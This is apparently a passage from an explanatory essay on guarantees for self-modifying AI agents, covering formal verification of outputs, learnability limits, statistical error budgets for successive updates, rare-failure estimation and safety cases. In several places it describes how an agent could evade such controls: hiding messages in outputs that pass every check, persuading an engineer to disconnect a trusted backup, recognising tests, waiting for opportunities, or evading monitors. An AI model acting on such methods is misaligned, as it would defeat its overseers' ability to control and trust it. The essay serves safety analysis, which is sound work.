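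Another approach is to stop demanding proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can consider its successor's conclusions very probably true without proving that they always are. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve themselves. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

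The Löbian obstacle also limits what Theorem 4.1 offers in practice. The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. Schmidhuber observes that a proof that favours one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the rewrite's benefit depends on the new proof searcher being reliable, the machine may be unable to produce that first proof.

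### Proof about what a system may do to the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Omohundro, proposes passing an AI system's outputs through a separate verifier before they take effect, so the system doesn't have to prove anything about itself. The verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to predict what an output would do, then checks the prediction against a safety specification, which describes the states the world must not enter.

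The guarantee covers the agent's outputs, which is a large advantage when the agent modifies itself. The agent can rewrite itself any number of times without invalidating the guarantee, provided that it can't reach the model, the specification or the verifier. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the approach aims to contain a system and still get useful work out of it, and isn't concerned with the system's goals or thoughts.

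Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, is that the symbolic rules we have for physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near complete, and that nobody can measure the state of the world precisely enough. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land on Mars or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

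Defenders answer that a model can be true without being exact. It might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If every such statement is true, a proof based on them holds for the real world, even though the model leaves out a great deal. However, the verifier also rejects many safe actions. For example, to guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins could help it through the membrane of a human cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

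The two sides disagree most about biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown and that the proofs would need quantum chemistry. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such models could be both true and informative enough to be useful. Defenders consider the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people will do.

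The commenter also argues that if the guarantee were real, the monitoring after deployment that the defenders recommend would be pointless. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor that compares predictions with observations can reveal that it is wrong. The system can then switch to a simpler controller.

A related design makes the proofs easier. The verifier has to show only that a trusted backup could still take over, not that an advanced controller will always behave safely. At the waterworks, the verifier would check before each of the successor's actions that the old controller could restore clean water from the resulting state. It needs to look only about two steps ahead, and it can approve a successor that plans to stop work at hour 918, because the old controller would take over then. The design fails if an action disables the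 backup in a way the model doesn't include, such as persuading an engineer to disconnect it.

A harmful system might also hide a message or a malicious instruction in an output that passes every check. The defenders would require a proof that the output is the *only* correct solution. The system could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most tasks have many acceptable solutions, and a choice among 1,024 of them can convey ten bits.

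A comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* accepts most of Dickson's specific points but reaches a different conclusion, partly because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics. That improvement doesn't supply the model or the specification, though. The defenders want people to write both with help from narrow AI tools and to be able to check every line.

Verifying the network itself, rather than its outputs, would require a precise account of how it works. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought such an account by breaking models down into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has now shifted to work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text has made more progress,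 though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He argues that neurons in an early image model looked like jumbles of unrelated concepts mainly because the model's design was flawed and the tools for studying it were weak. With ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Even if he is right, understanding individual neurons is not a proof of what the whole network does on every input, and a self-modifying agent would need a new proof after each change.

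### Keeping the agent able to learn

A more modest guarantee is that an agent's changes won't destroy its ability to learn from evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, found the exact condition for this in a standard model of learning, where the agent sees examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution and chooses a rule for labelling them. A set of rules is *learnable* if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal rule in it with high probability, whatever the distribution.

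Wang and colleagues consider the set of every rule that a self-modifying agent could reach through its own way of choosing modifications. They prove that this set is learnable if and only if its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. A higher dimension means that the rules can fit more patterns, including accidental ones.

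Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. A version that can express only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but infinitely many such versions may together contain every conceivable rule. Wang and colleagues also give a more realistic example, an agent that fits polynomials to data and raises their degree whenever this improves the fit. Each increase looks justified, but without a limit on the degree, no number of examples can guarantee a good result.

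Their remedy is a rule with two gates:

- **Validation.** The new version must do better than the old one on separate test data, by a margin of at least 2ε + τ, where ε covers the possible error in the test results and τ is the smallest real gain worth having.
- **Capacity.** Every rule that the new version could express must belong to a set that people fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most K.

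With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the set has 10%, and τ is one percentage point, it can make at most 20 changes. The agent can reuse the same test data for all of them, because ε covers every rule in the set at once. But ε grows with the capacity K, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K/n}$ for n test examples. With a constant of 1, a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, ε is about one percentage point, so a change must score at least three points better on the test data to be accepted.

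The "only if" half of the theorem shows that an agent with unlimited capacity has no guarantee that holds for every distribution of data, but not that such an agent will learn badly from the data it actually encounters. Wang and colleagues point out that modern networks often do far better than worst-case bounds predict. Their result that self-modification *will* destroy learnability also assumes an agent whose utility function rewards capacity for its own sake.

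The guarantee covers prediction, and an agent may predict people's wishes perfectly without caring about them. It holds only if the agent can't alter the gates. Wang and colleagues explain that this leads to a regress, because whatever guards the gates needs a guard too. They suggest requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit on capacity, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. If the agent's actions change the data it sees, the proof no longer applies as it stands.

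### An error budget for endlessly many changes

Builders who know how many changes to expect can divide the permitted chance of error equally among the tests. If the changes never end, equal shares eventually add up to more than any limit, however small they are, so the shares have to shrink. For a total chance p, the t-th change can have

$$\frac{p}{t(t+1)} = p\left(\frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{t+1}\right)$$

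When we add these up, each negative term cancels the next positive one. The first t changes use p(1 − 1/(t + 1)), so the total never exceeds p, even over infinitely many changes. As with a fixed number of changes, the tests don't have to be independent.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) uses this budget to replace Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. The system freezes the current version and the candidate, reserves the next share of the budget, and only then draws new test cases to compare them. It installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that share. A failed test also uses up its share, so the system can't keep testing until a candidate passes by chance. With probability at least 1 − p, every change the system ever accepts improves its true average score.

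Later tests need more evidence, but not much more. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a standard test will accept a candidate with a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β if the number of test cases exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

where α is the share of the budget for that test. The table uses a total budget of 5%, a gain of 0.02 and a 90% chance of accepting it.

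| Test | Permitted chance of error | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 126,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 158,000 |
| 1,000,000th | $5 \times 10^{-12}$% | 249,000 |

The millionth test needs only about four times as many cases as the first. But if the number of cases can't grow, good changes stop passing. In a simulation with at most 512 cases per test, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 passed 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level the budget allows for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence in each test stays below a fixed limit, the expected total number of changes the system accepts is finite.

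In one of their experiments, a program tuned a numerical integration method over 40 rounds in each of 2,000 runs. When the program adopted whatever looked better in a quick test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many test comparisons. A plain 5% limit at every test also led to no errors, with fewer comparisons. In simulated tasks, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the final performance was slightly worse.

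They also ran the method on an image classifier for two rounds. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws, and the system installed it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the system kept the first. This shows that the procedure works, but two rounds can't show how it performs over a long series.

The standard each update must meet also matters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on medical prediction software by Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), which describes how a product can deteriorate when each update only has to be *not much worse* than an approved version. If each update may be half a point worse than the last, 100 updates can lose 50 points without failing a test. Requiring each update to be strictly better than the current version prevents this.

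The budget applies to a fixed score, fixed test conditions and a verifier that the system can't rewrite. Wu and colleagues mention SEA, a 2026 system that uses their method in a broader agent, without a proof that the agent stays safe when its changes alter the data it encounters. The budget limits how often a bad change is accepted, but not how bad that change can be. Suppose a successor scores 0.01 higher than its predecessor in 999 of 1,000 situations and 0.9 lower in the last, where it floods the town. Its average gain is about 0.009, so a correct test should accept it.

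### Estimating failures too rare to observe

To catch that successor, the builders would have to estimate the probability of the disaster separately. Direct testing is enough for failures that occur in one case in 1,000, but not for much rarer ones. Two other methods need fewer trials.

One way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is *importance sampling*, which means producing the dangerous circumstances on purpose and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose the engineers at the waterworks believe that the successor could poison the water only if a drought and a sensor fault coincide, which happens in one hour out of a million. They simulate 1,000 such hours, and the successor fails in 200 of them. The estimated probability of failure is 20% of one in a million, or one in five million per hour. With direct testing, they would need about 15 million hours without a failure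 to show with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than that.

The estimate depends on the engineers having found the right circumstances. If the climate changes and the coincidence becomes ten times as common, they can multiply the estimate by ten. If the successor modifies itself, the 20% no longer applies, but the rarity of the coincidence still limits failures *from this cause* to one in a million. There is no such limit on failures from a cause that the modification introduced, because the engineers never looked for it in their simulations.

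The other method is to extrapolate from near misses. Suppose the engineers score each decision by how close it came to disaster, with disaster at 100. The highest score is 40 across 1,000 decisions, 50 across 10,000 and 60 across 100,000. If the highest score keeps rising by ten points for every tenfold increase in decisions, they should expect a disaster about once in a billion decisions.

This assumes that disasters come from the same process as near misses, only more extreme. That assumption may be reasonable for water pressure, but the agent that chose the wrong action only after the rare perception α would have produced no near misses. A successor that waits for an opportunity, or that recognises tests, would look just as safe. The method is better suited to accidents than to deliberate harm, and the trend it extrapolates describes the version of the agent that made those decisions.

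### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. It can combine proofs, tests, estimates and expert judgement, so it is the most flexible of these guarantees and the least certain. It starts with a main claim, such as "the successor won't poison the town", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that reviewers can examine.

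The weakest part of such an argument can account for most of the overall risk. Suppose the calculated chance of disaster is one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 5% of 10%, or one in 200. Making the calculation a thousand times more precise would hardly change this figure, but a second argument that doesn't share the mistake could change it a lot. The same arithmetic applies to proofs, because their assumptions may be wrong.

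Self-modification can undermine three kinds of argument that a system is safe. The argument that the system is unable to cause a disaster fails if a successor gains the missing skill. The argument that people would catch any attempt depends on how well the monitors work against the current version, and a successor may be better at avoiding them. Evidence that the system has no harmful goals, for example from its training or internal activity, no longer supports the argument if those goals change, which may happen without any visible sign.

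After a modification, the only parts of a safety case that still hold are those about things the agent can't change, such as a valve whose physical size limits the dose of chlorine. The developers have to renew the rest. They can specify in advance that the case expires if there is a new version, wider permissions, or tasks longer than any in the tests. If the agent decides when to modify itself, they also need evidence that it can't meet one of these conditions without their noticing.
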